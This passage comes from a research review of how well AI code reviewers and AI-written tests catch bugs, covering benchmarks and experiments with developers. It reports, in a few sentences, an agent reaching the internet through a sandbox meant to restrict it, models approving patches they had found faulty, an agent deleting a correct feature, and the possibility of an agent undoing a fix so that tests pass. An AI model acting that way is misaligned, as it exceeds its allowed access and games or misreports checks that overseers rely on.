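| GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 36% | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
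| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

Some of this progress comes from longer reviews. Opus 5 writes nearly three times as many findings as Opus 4.6, which seldom listed as many as five. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the share of bugs found in the top five findings rose by 24 percentage points, while the share ranked first rose by only six. The extra findings do include real bugs, since recall within the top three also rose, from 47 to 63 percent. But CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the other findings were wrong.

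If agents and people missed bugs independently, an agent would do equally well on bugs caught before the merge and bugs caught after it. Every model in the table did worse on the later bugs, which had escaped human review. Opus 5 found 64.2 percent of them, compared with 79.6 percent of the bugs caught before the merge. The two sets come from different records and may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the shared blind spots in the N-version experiments. Even so, 64.2 percent is a strong result, because human reviewers had missed all of those bugs.

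Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50 percent of the bugs and that humans and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent. The human figure follows from the design, since half of the tasks were chosen because a reviewer caught the bug. The even split is not quite arbitrary, because the researchers came across caught and missed bugs about equally often while collecting data. But the human figure excludes bugs nobody has found yet, so it can't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person.

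Detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on the company's own code. The company's repositories average more than 100,000 source files, against about 3,000 for the public ones. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in the company's repositories are visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the public ones, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. The models may also lack the specialised knowledge that the company's code requires.

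Another possible reason is that models saw the public projects, and perhaps the fixes, during training. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* offers some evidence against this. Given only descriptions of problems in Django, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced about two thirds of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from the descriptions. But when it reviewed patches at medium effort, it accepted 64 percent of the wrong ones for problems whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 27 percent where it remembered part of the fix. A model that knows the official fix may accept a wrong patch because it resembles that fix, but the study had only 54 of these wrong patches, and the fully remembered problems may simply have been harder to review.

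### Where the agents go wrong

Bugs in large changes are harder for agents to find, as they are for people. In a statistical model that accounts for other features of the task, Yang and colleagues found that increasing the size of a change by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.59. That would lower a 60 percent chance to 47 percent. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mix source code, tests and configuration. The same was true of pull requests that fix another bug, perhaps because the agent concentrates on whether the fix works. The total size of the project made no clear difference.

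AI reviewers' odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files, outside libraries or the program's behaviour when it runs. A human reviewer would also have to look something up to find bugs of the second kind.

The agents opened the file that contained the known bug in 95.6 percent of runs and reported some problem in that file in 80.2 percent, but they identified the bug itself in only 56.2 percent. So diagnosing the bug was harder for them than finding the right file.

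Running the program can settle a doubtful diagnosis, but the agents seldom did so. Only 8 percent of their steps executed code, while 75 percent read or searched it. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 9.7 percent of steps against 6.9, and this occasionally paid off. When it reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on nine of them and showed that it worked on two. (The sandbox was supposed to restrict internet access. The researchers later audited the runs for cheating and found none.)

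Agents also accepted false descriptions of code. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the pull request's description and a code comment both described behaviour that the code did not have, and every model endorsed the faulty line. Coding agents write fluent descriptions of their own changes, so this weakness could matter more as they open more pull requests.

AI reviewers sometimes identify a fault and approve the change anyway. In the Django study, the three Claude models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. A human reading the feedback could still act on it, but an automatic gate that uses only the verdict would merge the patch. Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, later judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request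 did not require the behaviour that the failing test checked.

### Better prompts or more agents

The cheapest improvement that Yang and colleagues found was changing the review prompt. GitHub's standard prompt limits the model to reporting important findings. They replaced it with a prompt for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the new prompt raised detection by 5.3 points and cost about 10 percent less. Pooling five separate reviews by the same model raised detection by 4.7 points at about 5.5 times the cost. The largest gain from the new prompt was 5.8 points, with Opus 4.8, at 1.1 times the cost.

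The prompt barely changed Opus 5's recall within the top five findings, which rose by 0.3 points for bugs caught before the merge and fell by 1.8 points for those found after it. Its reviews grew from about six findings to ten, so an author would have had about four more comments to read. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can also make models criticise correct code more, which recall doesn't measure.

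GitHub Copilot nevertheless now sends the same change to several independent AI reviewers, eight at the highest setting, and merges their findings, according to 송 (2026) in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. At a budget of three dollars, mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3 to 66.2 percent. In CRBugBench, by contrast, a group of three different models did slightly worse than three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The benefit of mixing models probably depends on which models are used and which bugs are counted.

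### When most warnings are false

Every task in CRBugBench contains a bug. Most real changes don't contain a serious one, and a reviewer can raise false alarms on all of them. Let p be the share of changes with a serious bug, r the share of those that the reviewer flags correctly, and f the share of sound changes that it flags by mistake. If it raises at most one warning per change, its precision is

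r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which 5 percent contain a serious bug. An AI reviewer flags 72 percent of the faulty changes, which is about Opus 5's rate, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. The 5 and 10 percent figures are assumptions. The reviewer would raise 36 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 73 percent of its warnings would be false.

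| Changes with a serious bug | Correct warnings per 1,000 changes | False warnings per 1,000 changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| 20% | 144 | 80 | 64% |
| 50% | 360 | 50 | 88% |

Better recall would do little to raise precision. At a 5 percent bug rate, a reviewer that found every bug but still flagged 10 percent of sound changes would have a precision of only 34 percent. Cutting false alarms to 5 percent of sound changes, without improving recall, would raise precision to 43 percent. If a tool made at least one unfounded complaint about every sound change, as a reviewer that usually writes six findings easily could, its precision would be below 4 percent.

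A benchmark made up mostly of faulty changes hides this problem. *Sphinx* (2026) usefully includes sound changes, where the correct answer is "No comment", but they make up only 50 of every 500 examples. The reviewer in the table would reach 98 percent precision on that mix.

The Django study allows the same calculation with measured rates. Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches and 2 of 35 correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong, as in the pool these patches came from, about 65 percent of its rejections would be justified. If one in twenty is wrong, the figure falls to 33 percent. Although Opus 5.5 rejected more than half of the wrong patches, using it to screen patches when one in six is wrong would raise the share that are correct only from 83.3 percent to 90.9 percent.

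Models seem to edit good code often when their instructions invite them to find fault. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64 percent of runs, Claude Fable in 80 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in every run. In five runs, Fable deleted the feature that the pull request was meant to add. When the agents also had a separate checking program, which correctly reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. Five pull requests are a small sample, and the instruction to fix something probably encouraged the edits.

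### Benchmarks that measure precision

A benchmark that measures precision has to classify every finding, including those that match nothing in the answer key. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways. Its larger dataset covers over 500,000 public pull requests and counts a comment as useful if the pull request's author acted on it. The best precision on this dataset was 75.5 percent and the best recall was 49.9 percent, from two different tools. The benchmark also tests the tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests for which experts compiled a list of problems. On this set, the median commercial tool had a precision of 44.5 percent and a recall of 46.7 percent.

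Precision was lower partly because the experts' list was incomplete. At least three tools independently raised each of 41 concerns missing from the list, which had only 136 entries. When experts instead judged 150 comments directly against the code, they found that 60.7 percent identified real issues. Recall also fell sharply on changes of 1,000 lines or more, as it did on CRBugBench.

Results also depend on who runs the test. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* notes that Greptile reported 82 percent recall for its own reviewer, while a competitor, Augment Code, tested the same reviewer on the same five repositories and found 45 percent. DeepSource also sells code-checking tools. CodeReviewBench comes mainly from the AI company Martian, but one of its authors works at Greptile and another at Augment. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) draws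 its answer key from several sources, which is a sensible response to incomplete lists. Both authors work at GitHub, which also sells a reviewer.

An AI reviewer can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests, each with a known bug that somebody later fixed. Of the comments Google's Gemini Code Assist made, 78.0 percent were useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the bugs. Useful comments included suggestions about style, so the 78.0 percent isn't strictly the share of its bug reports that were correct.

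The best systems in CR-Bench-v2 found about a third of the bugs, compared with 71.9 percent in CRBugBench. Most of the difference probably comes from the models tested. GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both, found 33.7 percent of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4 percent of the after-merge bugs in CRBugBench. The set-ups differ enough that such a close match is partly luck, but a given model seems to perform similarly on both benchmarks.

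Finding bugs in a whole codebase is much harder than finding them in a particular change. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best recall (the share of those bugs found) was 20.8 percent, and the best precision (the share of reports that matched one of them) was 8.1 percent. Stronger models found more of the bugs mainly by making more reports, with little change in precision.

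Yet a panel of AI models judged 84 percent of the unmatched findings to be real bugs, and people who checked a sample largely agreed. Maintainers hadn't fixed them. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Some may be serious faults that nobody has noticed, but many are probably too minor or too rare to be worth fixing. A precision of 8 percent therefore underrates the agents, but counting all 84 percent as successes would exaggerate how much they improve the software.

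| Benchmark | What counts as a correct finding | Best recall | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | A bug that people fixed | 71.9% | Not measured |
| CR-Bench-v2 | A bug that people fixed after the merge | 33.7% | 78.0% of comments useful in the only commercial tool |
| CodeReviewBench, public pull requests | A problem that the author acted on | 49.9% | 75.5% |
| CodeReviewBench, 50 fixed pull requests | A problem on the experts' list | 46.7% (median) | 44.5% (median) |
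| PROBE | A bug that maintainers fixed within 18 months | 20.8% | 8.1% |

Most of these tests also show the reviewer a change only once, although real reviews go back and forth. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows defects through several rounds of discussion and revision. The best model it tested had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, just above 0.55.

### From finding a bug to fixing it

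Benchmarks measure how well an AI reviewer can detect bugs, and the best models now show considerable ability on public code. But benchmarks can't show how many bugs will be removed, because developers may not read the review, believe it or write a correct fix. They also can't show whether people check code less carefully once an AI reviewer has commented.

In the earlier example of doubled output, the AI check had to remove 64 percent of defects to keep escapes at 15 a month. Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of known bugs, which seems high enough if those bugs are typical of all defects, but the code's authors would have to fix about nine in ten of the bugs it found. With the same detection rate, if they fixed only six in ten and reviewers still caught 30 percent of the remaining defects, about 24 defects a month would escape. If reviewers also came to rely on the tool and caught only 10 percent,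 about 31 would escape, twice as many as before AI.

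## Experiments with developers

Measuring how people behave after an AI reviewer has commented requires an experiment with developers. The main one dates from the time of GPT-4, so its findings about the quality of AI reviews are out of date, but its findings about how human reviewers behave may still hold.

### Starting from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch, a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults in 12 programs. About three in ten made the program behave incorrectly, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

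Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. For one program, they worked from scratch. For another, they started with a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the third, they started with a perfect review, which pointed out every planted fault and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

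| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from the GPT-4 review reported about 50% more problems than those who started from scratch, but they found no more of the planted faults. The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted faults an average of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other problems GPT-4 raised, though their ratings agreed only loosely. In one program, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear. In another, it missed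 that a converter to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

Even the perfect review saved no time. Developers still had to read each comment, work out what it meant and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments with the perfect review, and 12 minutes when they wrote all the comments themselves. Total review time was also longer with either AI review, but with so few reviews the difference could be due to chance.

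The same caution applies to the main result. Tufano and colleagues' statistical model estimates the effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a planted fault at almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled those odds. Someone who finds half the faults unaided might therefore find anywhere from a third to two thirds of them with the review. So the experiment rules out a dramatic benefit from GPT-4's reviews, but a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

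### How much reviewers relied on it

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average. If developers using the reviews had kept all of those and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reached 71 percent. They reached 50 percent, which would mean they found only about 14 percent of the faults GPT-4 had missed, assuming they kept all the ones it had found.

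That estimate is rough, because it combines an average with a median and assumes that reviewers kept every correct finding. In the paper, they kept 89 percent of the AI's findings on average. If the same share applied to the planted faults, they would have found about 22 percent of what GPT-4 had missed. In the formula for escaped defects, h would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.14 to 0.22. The earlier worked example assumed that h falls from 0.3 to 0.1 when reviewers lean on the AI check, which now looks realistic.

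Such a fall may have happened because the faults that GPT-4 missed were hard for everybody to find, like the shared mistakes in the N-version experiments. Or the developers may have stopped looking once they had a list, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, but the lines that people commented on suggest that anchoring played a part. A typical review covered about as much code with AI help as without it, but reviewers who had read the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines, while the comments of those who worked without one were more spread out. In one example, three reviewers with GPT-4's help raised three problems in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers without it raised eight.

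On teams that ask two people to approve a change, the second reviewer is useful largely because they look at different parts of the code from the first. They are less likely to do so when both start from the same AI comments.

People also over-rely on automated suggestions outside programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting an incomplete code review takes a lot of effort, because the reviewer has to search the rest of the program for problems that may not exist.

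Earlier comments can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 participants, in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one missing check may well prompt a reviewer to look for others. Tufano and colleagues also cite a study of 106 participants by Fregnan and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to notice a bug if its file came early in the review. Reviewers' attention is evidently easy to steer, whether by earlier comments, file order or an AI review.

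As a remedy, Tufano and colleagues propose showing reviewers the AI review only after they have finished their own. This would not save time, but it should keep their search for problems independent of the AI's. The idea is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, since everyone who received an AI review had it from the start.

### What a stronger AI reviewer would change

GPT-4 found 42 percent of the planted faults, whereas the best model on CRBugBench found 72 percent of known bugs in much larger programs. The two tests are not comparable, but today's AI reviewers would surely do better than GPT-4 on a 200-line to-do list program. The results with the perfect review suggest how this would affect people's reviews, because people nearly always passed on a fault when the AI pointed to it. A reviewer who merely repeats the findings of an AI that detects 72 percent of faults will find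 more than one who works alone and detects half.

The old result therefore no longer supports the claim that AI reviews don't help people find serious faults. But anchoring still causes people to miss faults. If an AI reviewer finds 72 percent of the faults and the human finds half of the rest, 14 percent of all faults are missed. That rises to 24 percent if the human finds only 14 percent of the rest.

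Even when a review helps developers detect more problems, they still need time to read its comments. The perfect review was easier to use than a real one, because it had only four comments on average and all of them were correct. Real AI reviewers raise false alarms, and we can learn little from the experiment about how well people would spot them. The participants may also have behaved differently from people who use such tools every day. Regular users might learn which comments to ignore, or they might check less and less.

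There seems to be no published replication of the 2024 experiment with a current model, and in October 2026 Yang and colleagues still cited it as evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. Newer experiments mostly compare one form of AI help with another. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study at the car-software company WirelessCar, had developers review two pull requests in two modes, and they mostly preferred the one led by the AI. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) randomly varied how much explanation an AI reviewer gave across nine pull requests. Neither study included people reviewing without AI, so neither can show whether AI help improves on unaided review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of reviewers' over-reliance on automation as future work.

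### Who should see an AI-written fix

Two much larger trials at Meta tested who should see the AI's output. After a human reviewer comments on code, Meta's tool, MetaMateCR, drafts a patch to address the comment. It normally displays the patch only if the patched code builds and passes the automated checks. The code's author can then apply the patch with a click.

In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) called their experiments "safety trials", by analogy with medicine, because they were meant to check for side effects before a full release. In the first, from October to November 2024, both pull request authors and reviewers saw patches from GPT-4o, while a control group saw none. Pull requests with AI patches spent 5.5 percent longer in review. Reviewers spent 6.7 percent more time looking at them according to the results table, although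 the text gives 5.5 percent for this as well.

Meta withdrew the feature and asked engineers what had happened. Reviewers had felt obliged to check the AI's patches before approving a pull request. Review times rose with the number of patches shown, even when the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected them.

In the second trial, the team collapsed each patch on the reviewer's screen, though reviewers could still open it, and left the author's view unchanged. Time in review was 0.4 percent longer than in the control group and viewing time was 1.2 percent longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Authors applied patches for 10.5 percent of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.7 percent in the first trial.

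Collapsing the patches probably removed most of the delay, but the evidence is less precise than the figures suggest. Judging from the reported p-value, the true effect in the second trial could be anywhere from a 4 percent decrease in review time to a 5 percent increase. The trials also measured time but not defects. If the extra vetting caught some faulty patches, part of the added review time was useful.

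Still, the result is a good reason to show AI patches to authors rather than reviewers. An author has to respond to the comment anyway, and can read a suitable patch instead of writing one. A reviewer has already explained what is wrong, so the patch is extra code for them to check, and they feel responsible for it because it appears under their own comment. Google's comparable system instead has reviewers approve an AI patch before the author sees it. Maddila and colleagues point out that Google has not reported how this affects reviewers' time, and they doubt that reviewers should be responsible for fixing authors' code.

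Their argument applies best to repairs. If a change would expose customers' passwords, the reviewer should see the warning too, because the reviewer decides whether to merge the change.

### The missing trial of author-side checks

If AI output is most useful to the author, the obvious next experiment is to give authors an AI review before they ask anyone else to look. Tufano and colleagues left this to future work. Apart from experiments with tools that write tests, no published trial seems to have randomly assigned authors to check their changes with AI and then measured the remaining defects. This is the main experiment missing from research on whether AI checking can keep up with AI writing, because a check by the author could remove defects without adding to the review queue.

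The closest recent work lacks a randomly assigned control group. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes ARCTIC, a system that analyses each new change and, if the change is eligible, offers its author an AI-assisted self-review. The team counted the defects it later traced to self-reviewed changes. But authors opted in, and the system chose which changes were eligible. Careful authors may be more willing to review their own changes, and eligible changes may be safer to begin with. Either would make self-review look effective even if it did nothing, so the paper reports adoption instead of a causal effect.

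A proper trial would randomly give some developers an AI check before they submit a change, while the others work as usual. Randomising developers makes more sense than randomising changes, because someone who learns from a warning may avoid the same mistake in a later, unchecked change. Reviewers wouldn't know which developers had the check. The researchers would count escaped defects and reviewers' hours. They would also count pull requests, because a quick check might encourage people to submit more.

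Suppose that, as in the earlier invented team, better checking cuts the share of changes with an escaped defect from 10 percent to 6. Such a trial would need about 720 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The number would be higher in practice, because changes by the same author resemble one another and some defects stay hidden for years. But engineers at Meta submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day, so a large company could collect enough changes quickly. Following them for long enough to find the defects would be harder.

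### Code written with an AI assistant

Other trials gave developers AI help with the whole task, which mixes checking with writing. GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran one itself and published it in 2024 as *Does GitHub Copilot improve code quality?* It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience and randomly assigned them to work with Copilot or without AI. The task was to build part of a web server for restaurant reviews, and 202 developers submitted valid solutions.

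GitHub reports that developers with Copilot were 53 percent more likely to pass all ten of the trial's tests, and it describes the result as significant at the 1 percent level. The same post says that the 25 developers whose code passed every test went on to review the submissions. If those 25 were the only ones who passed, roughly 15 had Copilot and 10 did not. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the reported significance.

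GitHub defined "code errors" as faults such as unclear names, missing documentation and overlong lines, and excluded anything that stops the program from working. The reviewers, who didn't know which submissions came from Copilot users, found an average of 4.6 of these errors in those submissions and 5.4 in the rest, a difference that reflects tidier code rather than fewer bugs. They were also 5 percent more likely to approve code written with Copilot. The trial is some evidence that AI help doesn't lower the quality of a small, well-specified program, but it isn't evidence about large codebases or about what happens when the same developers produce twice as much code.

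Code that is tidy when first written could still be hard for another developer to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistance affects how easily others can change code, in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 of them with AI assistants. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to 75 new developers, who extended them without using AI or knowing who had written the code.

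| Result when a new developer extended the code | Original author used AI | Original author did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken (median) | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, from 1 to 10 (average) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code that tests run (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Developer's own sense of productivity, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on the AI-assisted code. The experiment found no sign that AI assistance makes code harder to maintain, but it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

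Random assignment decided only which solution each new developer received. The original authors mostly chose for themselves whether to use AI. If those who liked AI assistants were better or worse programmers to begin with, that difference carried over into the second phase along with the effect of the tools. Borg and colleagues adjusted for the original authors' skill in Java in a separate analysis, which suggested a slight improvement of 0.1 points in the quality score when the original author was a habitual AI user. The score, CodeHealth, is a product of CodeScene, where Borg works. It is based on patterns that make code hard to read, so a program with a high score can still give wrong answers.

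Developers who used AI finished the first phase in a median time 31 percent shorter than that of developers who didn't. The typical AI user added 123 lines of code, fewer than the typical non-user's 166, but four AI users each added more than 2,000 and one added 10,788. The 10,788-line solution had the second-highest quality score in the first phase. Its length could still have slowed review, because a reviewer would have had to read far more code to approve the same feature, including many comments, tests and a large styling library.

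The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used AI for autocompletion or chat. It did not cover agents that write entire features. A developer who uses one knows less about the code, and both that developer and the next may find it harder to change. They may also now have an agent to help them change it, which the experiment did not cover either.

### Whether an AI label makes reviewers more careful

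If reviewers knew a change came from AI, they might read it more carefully and make up for some of the added risk. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code before AI assistants were in common use, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so any difference in behaviour came from the label, not the code.

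Participants looked at labelled code for longer, though 20 of the 32 said the label had not changed how they reviewed. The label added about five seconds to the 15 they normally spent on a six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60 percent, to their time on a more complicated 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short, simple passages.

The title's claim of equal scrutiny rests on how far participants' eyes jumped between the points where they paused. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than reading line by line, and the label didn't change their length. This measure of care is debatable, because someone who reads the same lines in the same order but thinks longer about each may well be more thorough. Khojah and colleagues cite a study that linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more bugs. The label also included the AI prompt, which 14 participants said they had used,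 so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with it. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not count how many of them participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time did any good.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code and rated each piece and its author. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the author appeared to be a junior or a very senior engineer, and whether the description said that AI had helped to write the code.

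Disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings or to the number of comments. It changed the author's rated competence by -0.03 standard deviations (95 percent interval, -0.13 to 0.06). Earlier research found larger penalties. At a Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 percent less competent, but the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98 percent of the participants used AI to write code and 81 percent used it in reviews at least occasionally, which may explain why the penalty was absent.

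Some participants may have overlooked the disclosure, which was a single sentence in the description of the change. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed it. At least some had, since 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the description disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when it didn't. The study was also not preregistered.

The author's job title influenced the ratings. Reviewers rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when it appeared to come from the senior engineer, and rated the author's competence 0.18 higher. The effects were small, and reviewers wrote about as many comments in both cases. But the ratings suggest that people partly judge code by its author's reputation, which becomes a poorer guide when an agent wrote the code and the senior engineer only submitted it.

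Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. Partway through, the researchers began requiring every engineer to write at least one comment, because some had left none, even on code with planted bugs.

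## AI-written tests and machine-checked proofs

People and models review code mainly by reading it. Tests run the code, and a proof establishes how it behaves on every input it is meant to handle. AI can now write large numbers of both, but this helps checking keep up with writing only if they catch faults that would otherwise be missed.

### What makes a test useful

A test oracle is whatever supplies a test's expected answer. Some oracles are trivial, such as treating a crash as a failure, since hardly any program should crash. But to decide whether an invoice total is right, somebody has to know how the company calculates invoices.

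The usual measure of testing is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage is a bad sign, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run. High coverage is much weaker evidence of good testing, because a test that calls every function but never checks the results can reach 100 percent and still detect only crashes.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests can detect faults. A tool plants a small fault in a copy of the program, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and reruns the tests on this copy, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants the tests kill. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them, and the tool has to filter them out.

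Even well-known projects have tests that miss many planted faults. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted about 60,000 faults in and around recent changes to three Python libraries. The projects' own tests caught 59 percent of the testable faults in SciPy, 54 percent in Qiskit and 16 percent in pandas. Some of the missed faults were harmless, but a language model could write tests that exposed thousands of the others.

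### How a test can preserve a fault

Suppose a shop charges €5 for delivery, but delivery is free for orders of €50 or more. The programmer writes "if the total is greater than 50, charge nothing; otherwise charge 5", which wrongly adds the charge to an order of exactly €50. An AI then reads this function and writes three tests, taking the expected answers from what the code does.

| Order total | Correct fee | Fee the faulty code charges | Fee the AI's test expects | Test result now | Test result after the fault is fixed |
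|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €49.99 | €5 | €5 | €5 | Pass | Pass |
| €50.00 | €0 | €5 | €5 | Pass | Fail |
| €50.01 | €0 | €0 | €0 | Pass | Pass |

All three tests pass, and coverage is 100 percent. When a customer complains and somebody corrects the function, the middle test fails. The developer must then work out whether the test or the correction is wrong. A coding agent told to make all tests pass might undo the correction.

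Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the problem either. One obvious mutant changes "greater than 50" to "50 or more", which makes the program correct. The middle test fails on this mutant, so the tool would count it as a caught fault. A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the current code, whether or not that code is right.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests and made faulty versions that the existing tests didn't catch. For each version, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a test from the faulty code without seeing the correct version. They then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

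| Result of the AI-written test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In SciPy, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The AI wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

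Test generators usually discard or repair any test that fails on the current code, on the assumption that the test is wrong. They would have discarded the few tests that revealed a fault, but the researchers kept those tests to count them.

These percentages apply only to faulty code. If one change in ten contained such a fault, roughly 1 to 2 percent of all generated tests would preserve one. The planted faults may also differ from real ones, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model. A stronger model might be more likely to treat a failure on an ordinary call as a bug, although it could hardly infer the shop's delivery policy from the code.

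Between 83 and 91 percent of the bad tests still protected their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed. Most of the others stopped doing so because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. The simulation assumed that nobody corrected the tests by hand, so it overstates how long they last. But developers' own later tests exposed only 6 percent of the protected faults in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas, compared with 36 percent in SciPy.

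The natural remedy is to give the model a description of what the code should do. For the delivery fee, one sentence from the shop's terms would have been enough. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that deriving expected answers from written descriptions improved fault detection, but people still had to check those answers.

### More tests, and sometimes more faults found

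Before language models, the best-known test generator for Java was EvoSuite. It starts with random tests, refines them to cover as much code as possible and then trims the collection (*Coverage Isn't Enough*, 2025). *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two controlled experiments on EvoSuite with 97 participants. The tool raised coverage by up to 300 percent, but the people who used it did not find measurably more bugs. EvoSuite takes its expected answers from the program's current behaviour, so its users still had to notice which of those answers were wrong.

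A later experiment with language models had a better result. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025) gave 30 master's students an hour to find planted defects in a Java library, with help from tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers compared the students' results with those of 48 people who had done the same task by hand in an earlier study.

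| Average per person | With AI help | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branches covered | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

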